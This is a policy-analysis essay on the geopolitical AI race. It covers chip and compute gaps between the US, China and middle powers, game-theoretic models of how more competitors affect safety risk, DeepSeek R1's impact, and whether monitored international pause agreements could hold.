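Plentiful electricity can still help a country that has to use weaker chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The Chinese cluster would use more energy, and dividing the work among so many chips would be harder. China may have the electricity to run it, but Huawei had sold only about 907,000 910Cs by March 2026.

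A government could also overcome a chip shortage by concentrating its chips in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued in 2025 that the compute in a single project is what counts, and that American compute was split among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China concentrated its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up or even take the lead.

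By the later estimates, all of China had compute equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million. To match OpenAI, China would have to give one project about 85% of its AI chips and leave little for its other developers and their customers. Smuggled chips, about a third of the total, would be especially hard to gather openly. The project would then have only as much compute as one American company, and Washington could respond by pooling American chips. Still, pooling its chips is the most plausible way for China to remove its main disadvantage quickly, because it requires a political decision and no new technology.

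A coalition of middle powers would have to buy chips before it could train a frontier model. Leicht, who prefers that these countries trade with the United States for access, said in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed that only a frontier model of their own would fully protect them if access failed. He guessed that building one would take about $500 billion over four years and three million Nvidia Blackwell chips, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion. Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford this together, but Leicht doubted that any finance ministry would pay for a project that had no business case and that Washington could block by refusing to export the chips.

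### What kind of new approach might open a window?

A new approach would help a follower only if it made the leaders' chips, base models and customers less useful. Needing less compute would not be enough, because the leaders could also use the method, and on more chips.

A different kind of hardware is a better candidate. Chinese developers already have to write software for Huawei's chips, while American companies have good reason to stay with Nvidia's. If Huawei's stacked chips, planned for 2030, eventually outperformed conventional ones, Chinese developers would have years of experience that the Americans lacked, and a protected market in which to gain it. This fits the theory unusually well, but it depends on Huawei's design becoming better than whatever Nvidia sells by then.

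Training AI mainly on data from machines and factories instead of text and code could favour countries with a lot of manufacturing, including Japan, South Korea and Germany as well as China. No one has yet built a frontier model that way, so this is speculation.

CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that export controls cannot permanently stop China from making advanced chips, and that China will reach advanced AI capability within a few years. That may well be right, but the United States will probably have advanced further by then.

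Even if a Chinese developer found the right approach first, it might not keep the advantage for long. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that most of China's leading developers publish the details of their models. This helps them learn from one another and improve faster, but it also lets American companies learn from them. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. To stay ahead after a breakthrough, a Chinese company would probably have to stop publishing, which would also slow the idea's spread among other Chinese companies.

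### Does AI-run research make a lead compound?

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If a better model speeds up development of the next one, the leader's advantage could compound.

*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the search for further improvements. Suppose the leader's coding agent makes a training program 20% faster. The leader gains once, and a follower that copies the change gains the same. If the agent also makes every later search for improvements faster, the leader's rate of progress rises, and a follower with weaker agents cannot match it.

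Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a period of much faster progress was starting because developers were increasingly using AI to help train new models and the supply of compute was growing. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. tilmanr and Schaeffer cite this assessment as one recent reason to think that powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had expected.

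Gan's full model illustrates how a lead could compound. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that a leader going at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast with level-1 AI as with level-0 AI. The table applies these assumptions to a follower that stays exactly six months behind.

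| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap | Leader's research speed compared with the follower's, at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.6 times |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 5.1 times |

The lag stays at six months, but the gap grows twelvefold. If AI speeds up research this much, a lag that seems harmless at the start could be decisive by the end.

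Something similar may already affect the length of the tasks that AI can do. scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months, so a follower seven months behind would have agents that handle tasks less than a third as long as the leader's agents can. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives a doubling time of seven months, in which case the follower's agents would handle tasks half as long. Gradient Flow adds that a shortage of chips slows each round of testing and improvement, so Chinese developers' disadvantages reinforce one another. In April, it saw no sign that the American lead in coding agents was shrinking.

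This would affect a new entrant most. Leicht told Reed that coding agents already make up much of the leading companies' talent. American researchers who moved to a European project would work much more slowly without OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and the project would fall further behind while they built a replacement. A foreign project would have to buy access to the agents from the companies it was trying to overtake, and those companies or the American government could refuse.

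### What could stop a lead from compounding

Research gets harder to speed up as more of it is automated. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. This example leaves out the help AI gives people with the other three-quarters, but it shows how the slowest steps can limit overall speed. Research also cannot be split perfectly into parallel parts, so Parrack expects 3.5 times the compute to make it only about 1.9 times as fast.

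Theft could remove a lead in a day. Parrack argues that the American lead is illusory if another state can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves from state hackers. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A stolen model that could do AI research would be far more useful than a stolen chatbot, because it could work on its own successor. But the thief would have fewer chips to run it on. With equal models and Parrack's compute ratio, the American company would again do research almost twice as fast, so theft would let the follower catch up with the leader but not necessarily pass it.

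Measured lags do not yet show a runaway lead. Estimates of China's lag rose and fell during 2026, and on 3 December *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind. This does not rule out a compounding lead, because the capability gap may grow while the time lag stays the same. But if the leaders' agents were already speeding up research several-fold, and followers could not copy the results, the lag should have begun to lengthen.

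The leaders have also slowed themselves. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and argues that a steadier pace might have been no slower overall. In November, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, which directly interrupts the feedback from one model to the next.

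Delays of this length are unlikely to let a follower pass the leader. In the simple version of Gan's model, a six-week halt by all the American frontier labs would shrink the gap by about 21%. The leader would regain half of that loss within about five months of returning to full speed. A halt by Anthropic alone would matter less for the national lead, because OpenAI and Google would keep going.

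## Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

A follower can make the race more dangerous without passing the leader, if the leader cuts back on safety work to stay ahead. Economists and political scientists have built several models of this. In most of them, risk rises when more developers compete at a similar level, but a state that enters years behind is a different case. The risk figures depend on assumed inputs, so they illustrate how racing works and are not estimates of the real danger.

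### Two teams against five

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and the result depends on four factors.

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- **Safety** is the care a team takes, from 0 to 1. It equals the probability that the winning team's AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
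- **Enmity**, e, is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, so at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know. They may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to the score, so a careless team can beat a more capable one when μ is low. When μ is high, the most capable team usually wins.

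The mathematics is simplest when teams know nobody's capability. They all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. It has no reason to change s when the gain equals the cost:

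ε × s × e/μ = ε/n, so s = μ/(en)

More teams make the race less safe because a team is harmed by its own carelessness only when it wins, and it wins less often when it has more rivals.

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses safety x/k, where k = en − e + 1. If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. The best team chooses safety Δ/e, because at that level the second team gains nothing by becoming more careless. Safety cannot exceed 1 in any of the three cases. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster.

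| What teams know | Disaster risk with n teams |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ e |

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
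|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When carelessness can make up for a lack of skill (μ = 1), five teams are always more dangerous than two. When skill matters much more (μ = 5), the extra teams make no difference if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. Five teams become less dangerous than two once μ passes about 3.8 at an enmity of 0.5, or about 7.3 at an enmity of 1.

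A crowded race also hurts the competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff when capabilities are public. With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, that payoff falls from 0.44 with two teams to 0.20 with five.

### When a laggard gambles

In the public version of that race, a wider lead always makes the winner more careful. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found conditions under which a gap is more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two states are learning about a risky military technology, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand it better. A state that goes to the limit of its knowledge has the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both. A state that knows more can match a less knowledgeable rival's performance with a version it understands well.

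A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the laggard might gamble. Neither state learns anything new before the race ends, and each attempt has a 20% chance of ending it. The leader's attempt has a 19% chance of victory and a 1% chance of disaster. The laggard has to use the best technology it has, so its attempt has a 9% chance of victory and an 11% chance of disaster.

If only the leader tries, 5% of races end in disaster. If both try, each determines the outcome of half the races, and the risk rises to 30%, the average of the leader's 5% and the laggard's 55%. If the laggard catches up first, both can use the safer version and the risk returns to 5%.

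Whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity. It loses 1 in a disaster and e, its level of enmity, in a defeat, so its average loss from staying out is 0.05 + 0.95e. In the races that it settles itself, its average loss is 0.55 instead. It therefore gambles if e is above about 0.53.

The full model gives the same pattern. A gap is riskier than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well. The laggard stays out when enmity is moderate, or when it is so far behind that its technology hardly works, and the risk then rises if it later catches up. With three states, one leader and two laggards can be the safest arrangement or the most dangerous one, depending on the level of enmity and how well the laggards' technology works, so the number of competitors is not enough to predict the risk.

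Stafford and colleagues also asked whether middle powers should help a great power widen or close its gap with a rival. Either might reduce the danger in a particular case, but they thought reducing enmity might work better; in their model, higher enmity never made the race safer.

### What rivals know about each other

A weaker competitor can also win by luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. As before, performance is capability minus safety. The state with the better performance wins with probability

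P = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the better state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 95% if m is 30. Cutting corners is more tempting when a tiny lead almost guarantees victory, so the risk usually rises with m. A market in which the best model changes every few months looks less decisive than a race to build a single superweapon, though that could change if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

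Public information about capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but to take more risks if they learn that they are close. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information makes the race more dangerous only if m is above 6.

They illustrate this with two Cold War cases. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, everyone could see that the United States was slightly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. With long-range missiles, Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the United States built missiles as fast as it could, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. But the missile race suggests that a government could add to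 racing pressure by exaggerating the quality of its sovereign AI, even if that AI is no threat to anyone.

The model also covers races in which the loser runs dangerous tests. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose 45% less safety than if only the winner's precautions mattered (unless they would otherwise have taken every precaution). Each state's precautions protect it less because some of the danger now comes from the other state. A latecomer could therefore add to the risk even with no realistic chance of winning.

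### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what would persuade a company to slow down. It covers the same period as Gan's model of two rival countries, which ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists. An extra month gives safety researchers longer to work, which reduces the cumulative hazard. The "racing hurdle" is the smallest reduction for which a company will accept the delay:

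racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- **N** is the number of labs.
- **r** is the cost of waiting a month for the reward, set at 0.25%. The formula multiplies it by N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard, 1/N, but bears the full cost of waiting.
- **κ** measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. At 0.075, a head start of one month multiplies the odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a head start of a year multiplies them by 2.5.
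- **π** is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize. It is 0.5 with three labs. It falls as labs are added, because each lab also has some value of its own.

For three labs, Nr is 0.75% and the contest for the prize adds 7.5%, for a total hurdle of about 8.3% a month. A common rule for all three labs would have a hurdle of only 0.25%, because it would take the whole hazard into account and one of the labs would win the prize at any speed.

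| Labs | Racing hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

The middle row consists mostly of assumptions, and only the changes from it are results. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The size of the prize also affects the risk at least as much as the number of labs does. If early arrival counted for half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49%, lower than the table's figure for two labs.

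The rise in the hurdle from three labs to four depends on another assumption, that a fixed total hazard is divided among the labs, so each counts a quarter of it instead of a third. The fourth lab does not make speed more rewarding, since a lab's own gain from arriving a month earlier, κ(N − 1)π/N, is 2.5% with three labs and 2.4% with four.

Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed hazard. The hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four, so labs can slow down a little when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises because the fourth lab could also cause a catastrophe. If all four worked at the same speed as the original three, the risk would rise from 75% to 84%. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the slowdown was never large enough to cancel the added danger.

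### Racing for a prize that may not be worth winning

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that share a fixed pool of resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safer. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and both the pace and the risk increase. The direction is the same in both models despite their different assumptions about resources, which makes the result more credible.

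Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs everyone 100, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Reaching AGI is worth −20 on average, even to the winner. But a firm that stays out expects −60, because the disaster would reach it anyway. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −40. Even if its entry raises the chance of disaster to 65%, it expects −47.5, so joining is still better than staying out. A government that believed the great powers were heading for disaster could reason the same way, and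 its entry would make the disaster more likely.

An entrant could also make the race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private competitors become more careful in response. This response seems limited, judging by Gan's numbers. If one of three labs almost stopped its capability research, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% under a common rule. A cautious newcomer would probably reduce the risk by less than the lab that almost stopped, because all three original labs would still be racing.

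Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, look at when two firms would hold back out of self-interest. Safety research makes a rising level of AI capability safe. Once the more capable firm goes above that level, both firms face a risk of disaster. Starting from that level, both do better by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing if

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is a summary measure of the risk of disaster from racing, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. If joint progress at top speed raises profits by 20% a year and safety research moves half as fast, racing adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth. Holding back is then better for both firms if λ is above 10% a year.

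Two firms may race despite the danger. At intermediate levels of risk, each does best to match the other's choice to race or hold back. Racing stops being a stable outcome only when the risk is high. Holding back also becomes harder if firms can keep new models secret for a while, because one can build a lead before the other notices.

### An entrant that is years behind

Most of these models assume rivals of similar strength. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, and the labs in Gan's model are identical. A new national project in Europe or Asia would start at least a year behind the leaders, so the important question is how close it has to get before it changes their behavior.

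In the race with public capabilities, only the second-best team affects the leader. If Anthropic's nearest rival is three months behind, a new developer that is 18 months behind does not change how careful Anthropic is. Similarly, in the testing game with invented numbers, a follower mattered only if its lag was shorter than the time safety tests take.

The effect is more gradual in Gan's contest because a lab that arrives late still has some chance of winning the prize. If we extend Gan's formula to one leader and one follower, the leader wins with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−κ × lag)). If we also keep Gan's assumption that the prize is worth three times each lab's own value, the leader's gain from arriving a month earlier is κ × 3p(1 − p)/(3p + 1).

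| Follower's lag | Leader's chance of the prize | Gain from arriving a month earlier | The same gain with κ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 6 months | 61% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| 12 months | 71% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 24 months | 86% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 36 months | 94% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, a follower one year behind puts about two-thirds as much pressure on the leader as an equal would, and a follower two years behind puts about a third as much. Doubling κ, which makes early arrival count for more, increases the pressure from close rivals but makes distant ones almost irrelevant. China, at seven to nine months behind, is close enough to matter in either case, but a country that stays three years behind is not.

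The leaders also have close rivals already. In Gan's example with three equal labs, each gains 2.5% by arriving a month earlier. Adding a fourth lab that is two years behind doesn't change that figure. So a latecomer would add little to the pressure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already put on one another.

This conclusion has exceptions. Leaders respond to the progress they expect from a rival, so a well-funded coalition with a large order for chips could worry them long before it had a good model. Stafford and colleagues also warn that a frustrated laggard might deploy a dangerous system early. It would need a working system to do so.

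A latecomer could also cause its own accident, but models differ on whether it adds risk while it is still behind the leader. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most capable AI in existence creates risk, so a follower endangers no one until it catches up. In the version of Gan's model with a fixed hazard for each lab, every developer that goes through the dangerous stage adds to the total risk. Arriving late can reduce the amount it adds. Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the hazard at a given level of capability to 36% of what it was. A state two years behind would therefore face about 13% of the leader's hazard at the same level, but only if it had done or received the same safety research.

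### An experiment with people

The models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

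The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants made unsafe choices about equally often at 60% and 90%.

Across 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the clearest other pattern was that people copied their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round by 80% to 90%. Players who began the race with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

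The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each extra step ahead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, each extra step ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of another. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, another experiment needs to confirm them.

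The experiment also differs from the models in ways that matter for AI. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Every race had two players, so the results don't show the effect of adding a third. The experiment does suggest that seeing one developer be careless could make others careless too, even when they know the risks.

### After DeepSeek's R1

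DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best real example of a follower that suddenly appeared close behind the leaders. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and said the company would bring some releases forward.

OpenAI was already planning to release o3-mini when R1 came out, though the release eleven days later looks like a hurried response. Three days before R1 came out, Altman had announced that outside researchers had tested o3-mini and that it would be ready in about two weeks. Google and Anthropic must also have begun work on their reasoning models before R1 came out, though R1 may have affected when they released them.

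The government's change of direction also began before the alarm about R1. Trump cancelled the previous administration's main order on AI safety on the day R1 was released, as he had promised during his campaign. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress had called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The paper also argues that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If so, American officials may be responding partly to an imagined race.

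R1's effect is easier to see in companies' arguments. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and it asked the federal government to override state laws on AI. OpenAI would have benefited from lighter rules in any case, so this shows that a close follower is useful to companies arguing against regulation, but not that OpenAI would have accepted more regulation without one.

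These events show that R1 made American companies and officials feel more urgency, but not that any company dropped a planned safety test because of it. R1 was also only months behind, so the reaction to it is a poor guide to how the leaders would treat a country two years behind. Close competition also didn't rule out restraint later. In September 2026, when Chinese models were still less than a year behind, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea.

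## More states and the chances of an agreement to slow down

A government can make only its own companies slow down, so a lasting slowdown would need an agreement among all the states that could otherwise take the lead. Each additional frontier state means another government that has to consent, more data centres to inspect, and another suspect if signs of a secret project appear.

### Few parties and many

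The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Gan points out that a pause agreed by the United States and China alone would meet both conditions.

Oye's *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, from the same year, gives three reasons why cooperation is harder with more parties. An agreement becomes harder to negotiate and monitor. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, and if that government breaks the agreement, others may follow. And punishing a cheat burdens whoever does it, so each member would rather leave it to the others. The number of pairs of states that have to watch each other also grows faster than the number of states. Two states form one pair, three form three, and five form ten.

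Agreement is possible even among many states. In theory, patient governments can sustain cooperation in a group of any size by threatening to retaliate against those that cheat. Nearly every country also joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the protocol is an imperfect precedent for AI, because a country that secretly kept making those chemicals could not use them to dominate the others.

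The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, is a closer comparison because it began with two parties and ended with five. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four agreed in 1992 to take on the treaty's obligations, but Ukraine held out for security assurances and compensation, so the treaty took effect only in December 1994. By December 2001 the United States and Russia had each cut their forces to the limit of 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them, and the other three states had none.

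The extra parties thus delayed START and won further concessions, but did not prevent it. However, the three new states had inherited weapons that they had not built and could not easily use. A state that had just spent a fortune reaching the AI frontier would probably ask for much more in return for slowing down.

More states could also make inspection harder. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn valuable training methods, and each additional party might want to send inspectors.

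### A pact between two countries

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Gan's agreement game models whether such a pact could hold if either country were tempted to cheat. The game's numbers are assumptions, so its dates are illustrative, not forecasts.

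Each country either pauses or advances in secret. The table gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they expect to share equally unless one cheats successfully and takes it all. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, but a country that secretly advances while the other pauses can expect 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and end up with 1.0 each.

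Monitoring changes this if the honest country can restart its own programme in time. A cheat that the other side catches gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Let p be the chance of detection. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

2.5 = (1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0, so p = 0.7/2.2 = 32%

The chance of detection, p, depends on how hard the inspectors look and how long they have. If monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the honest country has w months to respond, then p = 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires mw = 0.383. The follower in Gan's main case needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, so w is at most 12 and m must be at least 0.032.

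Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 × m, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that level of monitoring, inspectors need a response time of at least 0.383/m, or about 6.9 months, to deter cheating. If they have less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

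The response time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips from its first day and reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
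|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The two amounts meet at month 18.9, after which neither country would agree to pay, but Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If the honest country needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. A verified promise by both sides to do the same safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

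Even these dates assume a low standard of monitoring. Monitoring barely good enough to deter cheating would still miss 68% of attempts, so the agreement relies on governments weighing the odds as Gan assumes. The dates also depend on the assumed dangers. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At first, a country that discovered cheating would rather let the cheat go ahead than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. With these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4.

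### A stronger rival, and a third one

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, compared with 12 for the weak follower in the main case. Deterring the stronger follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12/4.4), which neither country would pay for at Gan's prices. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

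Parrack puts a leading Chinese company's own research at about half the American pace, so China may already be closer to this case than to the main one. Gan finds that a follower at 42% of the leader's pace could support an agreement for only 2.5 months, and a follower at 71% could not support an agreement at all.

Gan's game has only two players, but a simple extension shows how a third might change it. Suppose three equal countries each expect a third of the control, and the risks and each country's spending on monitoring stay the same. A country that cheats successfully still gains all the control, and if the others catch it, all three race. Each country gets 1.9 from restraint and 0.6 from racing, so the gain from the agreement falls from 1.5 to 1.3. But successful cheating is still worth 3.2, so deterring it now takes a 50% chance of detection instead of 32%. The countries would need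 14.4 months to respond, more than the 12 they have at the start of Gan's main case. The honest countries would also get 0.6 whether or not they restarted, so their threat to restart would barely be credible.

This extension is deliberately harsh, because a real latecomer would expect much less than a third of the control. That would leave more for the other two, but in Gan's game the country with the smaller share gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the follower expects 40% of the control instead of 50%, cooperation ends at month 2.9.

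A third country could also help by supplying inspectors whom both great powers trust more than each other's, or by adding to the penalties for cheating. Which effect would be larger depends on whether the country has its own frontier programme to protect.

### States outside the agreement

A latecomer too slow to catch up with the leaders while they keep advancing could still do so if they stopped. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them, probably in a couple of years. Gan's formula gives a similar time, about 21 months, for a state that starts two years behind with a tenth of the leader's compute and no help from the leader's research.

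Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty is meant to include every country but leave decisions to a few. MIRI's *Summary* explains that an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would act unanimously and approve surprise inspections. Other states would join but have no vote. Security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses would encourage them to join, or sanctions would pressure them to.

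A new frontier state would strain this design. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit states with significant power or leverage over AI, and under a unanimity rule each new member would gain a veto. A state might build a frontier programme partly to get that veto.

The draft treaty would also affect countries far from the frontier. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. Training the Emirati model Falcon 180B took almost four times the permitted compute. Every sovereign programme of that size therefore gives another government something to lose from the treaty, even if its models are years out of date.

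### Rivals, allies and partners

How much a newcomer complicates an agreement depends on who controls its chips and its decisions. An independent rival with its own supply of chips could refuse to sign, and the other states would have few ways to stop it short of sanctions or force.

An ally inside the American supply chain has less freedom. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that this leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington could probably get such a project to join a pause by threatening to withhold its next delivery of chips. But Beijing might suspect Washington of hiding a project in the ally's data centres, so it would have more sites to inspect even if it had no additional government to persuade.

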